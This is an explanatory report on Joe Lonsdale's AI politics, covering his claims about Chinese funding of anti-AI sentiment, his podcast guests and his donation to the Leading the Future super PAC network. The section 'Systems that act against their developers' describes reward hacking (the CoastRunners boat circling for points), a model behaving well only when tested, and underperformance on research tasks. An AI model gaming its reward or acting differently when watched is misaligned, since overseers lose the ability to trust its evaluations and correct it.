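Lonsdale has claimed that China funds groups that spread fear of AI. He also told Bair that the "demonization" of data centres was "obviously, China spending a lot of money on TikTok", but gave no sums, accounts or names in that interview. In early 2025 he told Fox News Radio that he disagreed with President Trump's support for TikTok because the app let China decide what becomes a trend in the United States. In January 2026 a joint venture with mostly non-Chinese owners took over TikTok's American business, and ByteDance, the Chinese parent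 company, kept just under a fifth. China could still pay people to post there, as it could on any platform.

Investigators have found only a small Chinese operation. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a cluster of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, that produced comments and images blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. The company banned the accounts and found "no evidence of meaningful breakout" beyond the operators' own activity. In *The theory taking the rich by storm*, Brumfiel (2026) quotes Ben Nimmo, who leads OpenAI's threat investigations, as saying that "the debate existed already". OpenAI needs data centres and so had a strong reason to exaggerate the threat, which makes its modest finding fairly credible. However, it could identify only operators who used ChatGPT, and others may have used different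 tools.

The Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank that promotes bitcoin, has made a broader case. It cites hostile coverage in Chinese and Russian state media, money from foreign billionaires, and American nonprofits funded by Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman in Shanghai with reported ties to the Chinese Communist Party. It says Singham's network has opposed American AI infrastructure for nearly five years. If Lonsdale means groups like these, his claim has some basis. Masley (2026), in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, reviewed the main reports and accepted that Singham-linked groups had helped block data centres in one or two places, alongside many angry residents. He judged their effect tiny compared with the local backlash.

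Some accusations against named groups look much less credible when checked. Kevin O'Leary, a television investor with a stake in a giant data centre in Utah, claimed two local organisations were Chinese "cells". One of them, Alliance for a Better Utah, said O'Leary had claimed it received millions of dollars from the Chinese Communist Party. Brumfiel reported that the group's tax filings showed revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, similar to the previous ten years.

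All of this evidence concerns data centres or general hostility to American AI. The groups that warn of catastrophe have other, well-known backers. The largest is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Many of these groups also want limits on chip exports to China. Beijing opposes those limits, so it would be strange for China to pay for that advocacy. Lonsdale's complaint in Austin about OpenAI and people close to Anthropic also concerned American money.

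Public opinion has turned against data centres very quickly, which may be why people suspect covert influence. Masley cites two polls by the news site Heatmap. In August 2025, registered voters were evenly split on having a data centre built near them; by May 2026, 21% were in favour and 71% against. The timing doesn't rule out an effect from the Chinese accounts that OpenAI banned, which were active during the winter between the polls. But posts that hardly anyone saw can't have changed the minds of tens of millions of people.

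Local opposition has already stopped some proposed data centres. Brumfiel points to San Marcos, Texas, where the city council blocked one in February 2026, and to Nottingham, New Hampshire, where a backlash led to the withdrawal of another in May. Many of the complaints are about local effects such as electricity bills, water and noise. Lonsdale treats some of these as legitimate. He told Bair that a data centre should "bring your own darn energy", lower its neighbours' property taxes and power bills, and be far enough away that they don't hear it. He dismissed the concern about water as fake and said golf courses probably use a lot more. Straight after blaming TikTok, he added that people had "other reasons" for distrust that needed to be addressed.

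Some in government have taken up the theory about China. Klippenstein (2026), in *Feds Think AI Critics Are Foreign Agents*, reports that Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department in June to investigate foreign influence on the data-centre debate. Cotton complained that the department had charged nobody in the alleged network under the law on foreign agents. In September Trump wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China. The same week, the Justice Department warned that people who further a foreign power's goals in public activity, including demonstrations, must notify the government or risk prosecution. The warning named no protests, but Klippenstein infers that it was aimed at AI's opponents. If Klippenstein is right, a claim that Lonsdale has helped to spread is now supporting the kind of unchecked government power that Lonsdale says he fears.

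### The arguments he hears

Lonsdale's podcast guests have included people who know the case for worry well, such as Tim Urban, whose 2015 essay on his blog *Wait But Why* introduced many readers to the idea that superintelligence could end in human extinction. *Tim Urban on Superintelligence, Mars, Fermi Paradox* (Lonsdale, 2025) lists a segment of more than eight minutes on whether to pause AI research. In his introduction, Lonsdale praises Urban's predictions for shaping how "many builders thought about the future" and asks what concerns Urban most, but he doesn't mention extinction or give either man's view of a pause.

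His exchange with Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and a major Democratic donor, is better documented. Both men are optimists, but Lonsdale's challenge was that Hoffman's party would slow AI down. According to *Reid Hoffman on AI Optimism* (Lonsdale, 2025), he pressed Hoffman on whether AI could overcome the Democrats' special interests, above all the unions. His example was Aurora, a self-driving truck company that Hoffman has backed, which is based in California but was launching its first trucks in Texas. Hoffman conceded that this was a major challenge and said he raised it with Democratic governors.

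Other guests have largely shared Lonsdale's priorities. *Marc Andreessen on AI, Robotics & America's Industrial Renaissance* covers tariffs, robots and the bottlenecks that might hold up an AI boom. In *Inside the White House and the AI Race*, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, makes much the same case for a federal AI standard as Lonsdale does.

In October 2026 Lonsdale interviewed people with a different outlook from his own. A few weeks after criticising Anthropic in Austin, he released an hour-long conversation with two of its employees, Sholto Douglas and Nicholas Marwell. He billed it as covering "Optimism vs Risks" and "Regulatory Capture", so he raised at least the topic of his complaint with them. Later that month he interviewed Rayan Krishnan, whose company Vals AI tests frontier models independently of their developers. That work resembles the audits he wants for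 government, except that developers are free to ignore the results.

### Systems that act against their developers

Lonsdale's published answers nearly all assume that a person or a government decides what an AI system does. The dangers he lists come from "bad guys", and his remedies would restrain officials or improve the character of engineers. He has not given a reason to think that developers will keep control of much more capable systems. The closest thing to one is an argument by a guest, Andreessen, who in 2023 challenged the usual assumptions about superintelligence.

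Misalignment can arise without anyone meaning harm. Developers often train a system by rewarding behaviour that scores well on a measure that only approximates what they want. The system can therefore improve its score while getting worse at the real task. A very capable system might also recognise when its developers are testing it, behave well then and act differently afterwards.

A standard example of the first problem comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that OpenAI used in 2016 to train a program. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the developers expected that a program with a high score would also finish the race. Instead, the program learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, scoring higher than human players without ever finishing.

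Nobody was hurt, and a model that performs below its ability on some research tasks is far from a catastrophe. But no hostile state or bad actor was involved, and auditing the government's use of AI would not have caught the problem. The transparency rule for the largest models that Lonsdale reportedly accepts might help if it required developers to disclose findings like this one, which OpenAI published voluntarily.

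## What has his political money done, and what do critics say?

Lonsdale has put money behind his opposition to state AI laws, though far less than his place among the named backers of Leading the Future, a super PAC network, might suggest. The network's main super PAC registered on 15 August 2025 with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which publishes federal campaign finances, then launched publicly later that month and said it had $100 million. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million*, listed Lonsdale as a supporter along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), the AI search company Perplexity and the investor Ron Conway.

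### How the network works

Leading the Future passes most of the money it raises to two affiliated super PACs. American Mission supports Republicans and Think Big supports Democrats, but their mission statements are almost identical. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) reports that each had received $20 million from Leading the Future by November 2026. Another super PAC, Building the Future, started advertising in October 2026 for candidates who favour data centres.

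The network also has a nonprofit arm, Build American AI, which does not have to name its donors. It can run ads that praise or criticise a candidate's record on AI, as long as they avoid phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat".

Josh Vlasto and Zac Moffatt lead the network. Vlasto used to work for New York Democrats Senator Chuck Schumer and Governor Andrew Cuomo, and Moffatt runs a Republican digital consultancy. Vlasto is also a spokesman for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024. Leading the Future copied Fairshake's method of supporting friendly candidates in both parties and spending heavily against a few critics. Moore (2025) recalled in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook* that Conway, a Democratic donor, had angrily left Fairshake over its $12 million in ads for Brown's Republican opponent.

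Like Lonsdale, the network wants one national framework for AI that would override state laws. Its stated mission is to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China gain the lead in AI, and to oppose politicians who support such policies. NOTUS called the phrase "national regulatory framework" an industry euphemism for blocking state laws. That is harsh, but Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the network did support overriding state laws without an equivalent federal standard.

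### Lonsdale's donation

Lonsdale's only donation to the network in the public record is $250,000 to American Mission. He gave it through his company Lonsdale Enterprises, which he also used to give $1 million to America PAC in 2024. Campaign Legal Center (2026), a group that wants stricter campaign finance rules, cites the page of American Mission's year-end report that lists the gift. The money arrived between 20 August 2025, when American Mission registered, and 31 December. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), which covers the main committee for the same months, does not list him as a donor.

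The disclosed gifts to the network's federal committees since its launch are:

| Donor | Recipient | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| a16z | Leading the Future | $50 million | August 2025 and February 2026 |
| Greg Brockman | Leading the Future | $12.5 million | September 2025 |
| Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $12.5 million | September 2025 |
| Ron Conway | Think Big | $500,000 | October 2025 |
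| Lonsdale Enterprises | American Mission | $250,000 | August to December 2025 |
| Perplexity | Leading the Future | $100,000 | August 2025 |

These contributions come to about $76 million, of which Lonsdale gave 0.3%. Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, each gave 50 times as much.

Some published totals are higher because they count a16z's money twice. The FEC form lists the firm's gift and then attributes shares of that same gift to its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Campaign Legal Center credited the firm with $50 million and the founders with another $25 million each. Koltai's figure of $125 million from a16z, its founders and the Brockmans appears to contain the same error.

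The network's own totals are higher. It said that it and its affiliates, including the nonprofit Build American AI, had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, which would make Lonsdale's share 0.2%. By April 2026 it put the total above $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Named donors to the federal committees had given about $51 million by the end of 2025 and $76 million by April 2026. The difference could be pledges or gifts to the nonprofit. The public has no way to know whether Lonsdale gave to the nonprofit as well.

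Apart from his $250,000, all the money American Mission reported came from Leading the Future. American Mission had spent $16.3 million on races by early December 2026, according to Citation Needed's tracker, *Leading the Future*, so his gift could have paid for at most 1.5% of that. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that American Mission accounted for more than three quarters of AI-related PAC spending on Texas congressional races through mid-March. Its candidates there included Chris Gober, a lawyer for Elon Musk. It also supported Republican Senate candidates in Louisiana and South Carolina.

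### The campaign against Alex Bores

Think Big paid for the network's best-known fight, which was in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. One candidate, Alex Bores, is a former Palantir engineer who says he quit in 2019 over the company's work for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), according to Bloomberg Government's *NY Congressional Candidate Faced Palantir Sexual Comments Claim* (2026). As a member of the New York State Assembly, he sponsored the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in 2025. He then ran for the congressional seat of Jerry Nadler, who was retiring.

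Leading the Future made him its first target in November 2025, when he "wasn't even close to frontrunner status" (Weigel, 2025, *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*).

Think Big spent nearly $120,000 on a first ad in December and $326,000 on a second in January 2026. The second ad said Bores had made hundreds of thousands of dollars building and selling technology for ICE. "ICE is powered by Bores' tech," the narrator said. The district is heavily Democratic, so this was a more promising line of attack than his AI bill.

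Bores's campaign sent Think Big a cease-and-desist letter calling the ad's statements "false and defamatory". City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* found that his time at Palantir had overlapped with an ICE contract and that the controversy over ICE began well before he left. Bores said he had never worked on that contract and had kept immigration work out of a Justice Department contract he did work on. Vlasto stood by the ad, accused Bores of hypocrisy and demanded that he disclose whether ICE had used any product he worked on. That demand suggests the network did not know, even though its ad had presented the matter as settled.

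Two current and three former Palantir employees told Fast Company that the campaign against Bores was opportunistic, and some of them thought the ads misrepresented his record, according to a summary of its article *A Palantir cofounder is backing a group attacking Alex Bores*.

Think Big's spending against Bores passed $1 million by mid-February and $2.4 million by early May, and ended at $8.2 million. Public First, a rival network that supports AI regulation, spent money supporting him. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises an analysis by The Intercept, which found that the two networks together spent $21.3 million for and against him. If both totals are right, about $13 million was spent supporting him.

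Bores lost the June primary to Micah Lasher, another Assembly member. He has since founded a group called Who Decides.

### Did the ads defeat him?

Bores's defeat doesn't show that the ads against him worked. Nearly a dozen candidates were running, and City & State had already described Lasher as one of two frontrunners in January, before most of the spending. Voters may have preferred Lasher regardless of the ads. They also saw many ads for Bores, so any comparison of polls would have to separate the effects of the ads for him from those of the ads against him.

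There is some evidence that the attacks helped Bores. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, said in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and finished within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin's group supports AI safety laws, so he has reason to present the attacks as a failure. Piper (2026), in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, made a similar case the day before the vote. Bores told The Intercept that the spending had helped "elevate the issue of AI".

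Bores rose in the polls during the attacks, but the attacks may not have caused the rise. He also had a popular issue and millions of dollars in outside support, and he might have risen further without the ads. The ads could also have made him famous and still lost him the few thousand votes he needed.

The network gained little in policy terms. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centres. After the primary he endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. The network may still have wanted to make an example of Bores to deter other politicians from writing similar bills. Public First's co-founder Brad Carson told NOTUS that his group wanted to free candidates from the fear that "the Death Star is gonna show up at your doorstep". Election results would not show whether legislators had dropped bills for fear of the network.

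The network's record in other primaries doesn't settle the question either. According to an article posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had supported had won their primaries, one had lost and two had yet to face voters. Public First had won every race it entered except Bores's. Since both sides won nearly all their races, they were probably choosing candidates who were likely to win anyway.

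### Palantir and the charge of hypocrisy

Bores said the network's backers had profited from Palantir's ICE contract and were "now using those funds to lie to New Yorkers and attack me". Lonsdale is the obvious person to name because he co-founded Palantir and kept a stake in it.

Vlasto replied that Lonsdale had given to American Mission, not to Think Big, and FEC records support him. City & State called this "a technical distinction", which is partly fair, because Leading the Future funds both affiliates and a gift to one can free money for the other. But American Mission received $5 million from the main committee in 2025, so Lonsdale's $250,000 can have made very little difference to what Think Big could spend. The charge has more force against the people who approved the ad, because it condemned a man for having worked at Palantir when their network had a Palantir founder among its named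 backers.

Lonsdale has made no known public remark on Bores or the ads. The closest he came was in a CNBC interview in November 2025, before the ICE ad ran. Wright, in *How allies of AI are ramping up their political donations*, quotes him complaining of "crazy populists" and a patchwork of state laws that "would just break all of this". He was arguing for preemption in general, and there is no sign that he chose Bores as the target or saw the ad's script.

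Some critics have exaggerated Palantir's role. *Bleeding the Future*, in which the boycott campaign QuitGPT asks politicians to refuse the network's money, says that "ChatGPT & Palantir" built the super PAC. Palantir is not among the super PAC's disclosed donors, and CNN corrected Wright's article to make clear that the company's current executives aren't either.

### Ads that leave out AI

Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns for and against midterm candidates. In Utah, Think Big praised the Democrat Ben McAdams for having "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement. In Texas, American Mission called Gober a "MAGA warrior". Both ads used money from Leading the Future, and neither mentioned AI. Public First's affiliates did the same in Texas, running opposite messages about Trump for a Republican and a Democrat.

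Political Bytes (2026) reports that the network's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, answered that the debate over AI was in its infancy and would evolve over future elections. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why a group founded to influence AI policy would avoid the subject. A more likely reason is that lighter regulation is unpopular. Wright cites a Gallup survey in which 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed. Avoiding the subject is legal and common among super PACs, but it leaves voters with little idea of what the donors hope to gain and makes it hard for the network to claim that voters who elected its candidates were endorsing its policy.

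### Where the money goes

Federal law requires a super PAC to name everyone it pays more than $200 in a year. In May 2026 Campaign Legal Center complained to the FEC that American Mission and Think Big had evaded this rule. Over 94% of American Mission's spending had gone to Summit Ridge Media Group, and nearly 97% of Think Big's had gone to Lantern Production Consultants. Both companies were formed in Delaware on 30 October 2025 and used mail centres in Nevada as their addresses. Neither had a website or any known client outside the network.

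Campaign Legal Center infers that the companies were passing the money on to the firms that did the polling and made the ads. The names of those firms matter because a super PAC and a candidate can illegally coordinate through a consultant who works for both. Bot Mutiny, citing The Intercept's analysis, reported that the network had sent more than $30 million through such companies by late October 2026. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

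The circumstantial evidence is strong, but the law is disputed. In 1983 the FEC told Walter Mondale's presidential campaign that it need not list its media company's subcontractors, because the company was separate from the campaign, had negotiated its contract at arm's length and expected to have other clients. Campaign Legal Center says the two Delaware companies don't meet those conditions. But in a similar case involving a committee called MAGA PAC, three commissioners voted to dismiss, partly because they thought the duty to list subcontractors applied only when the first company was a mere conduit. An FEC investigation needs four votes, so the complaint could fail even if its account of the companies is right.

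The complaint concerns the people American Mission paid and does not accuse Lonsdale of anything. American Mission disclosed his donation, but Build American AI, a nonprofit affiliated with a network he supports, has not disclosed its donors. Campaign Legal Center cites a Wired report that Build American AI was paying social media influencers to promote the American AI industry and present Chinese AI as a threat. Lonsdale has accused China of a similar practice, paying to shape opinion about AI on TikTok.

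### Do the donors buy policy?

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) argues that a few companies and investors are drowning out the public in decisions about their own regulation. It puts the AI industry's donations to super PACs and nonprofits before the midterms at more than $180 million, including Anthropic's money for the other side. The group proposes ending unlimited election spending, which would restrict both sides.

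Moffatt and Vlasto describe their donors' money as a defence against a larger threat. At the launch they spoke of "a vast force" trying to slow AI down, and in January 2026 they said that lawmakers should not let "demagoguery" distract them. Hunt asked how far policy would move in a "doomer" direction. These statements do not answer the objection that people with a financial interest in a law should not have so much say in it.

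Lonsdale himself made a similar objection in Austin when he complained about political money from OpenAI and people close to Anthropic. But OpenAI's president and his wife supplied a third of the disclosed money in the network that Lonsdale supports. His complaint is consistent if he objects only to companies that seek rules to keep out competitors, but not if he objects to AI companies' money in politics generally.

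Whatever the donors wanted, they had not bought federal preemption by December 2026.

### From the summer to the midterms

In July, the network's main committee had $31.5 million left after sending another $10 million to each affiliate, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). The committee then reported no new donations for the third quarter. Brockman told OpenAI's staff that he had no plans to give a second $25 million, according to Stan's *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (2026). He called the matter "so much of a distraction". In October, an aide to Conway said that Conway regretted donating at all.

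Supporters of regulation were raising more money. Anthropic had given Public First's nonprofit arm $40 million by November. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to a super PAC that favours regulation, according to *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Public First also started a $15 million project to win over conservatives. Two newer committees joined in October. Guardrails Alliance spent $1.2 million against candidates whom Leading the Future supported, and Tomorrow Together announced $4 million in spending. Public First gave another $3 million to a super PAC supporting Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, in his race for Congress.

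Hashim and Irwin concluded that Leading the Future was "in dire straits". Their newsletter, Transformer, had criticised the network since its launch, and the network still reported $34 million in hand in late October, though it had spent only $7.4 million on the general election. The Intercept found that 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general election races. Some of the network's late spending benefited Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas, who had co-sponsored a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act.

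Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. By Citation Needed's count, half of the network's $37.6 million in campaign spending had supported Republicans, 28% had supported Democrats, and 22% had opposed Bores. The network spent nothing against any Republican, which will not help its standing with the new Democratic majorities. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that the industry's groups had done poorly and the pro-safety groups well, but that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures.
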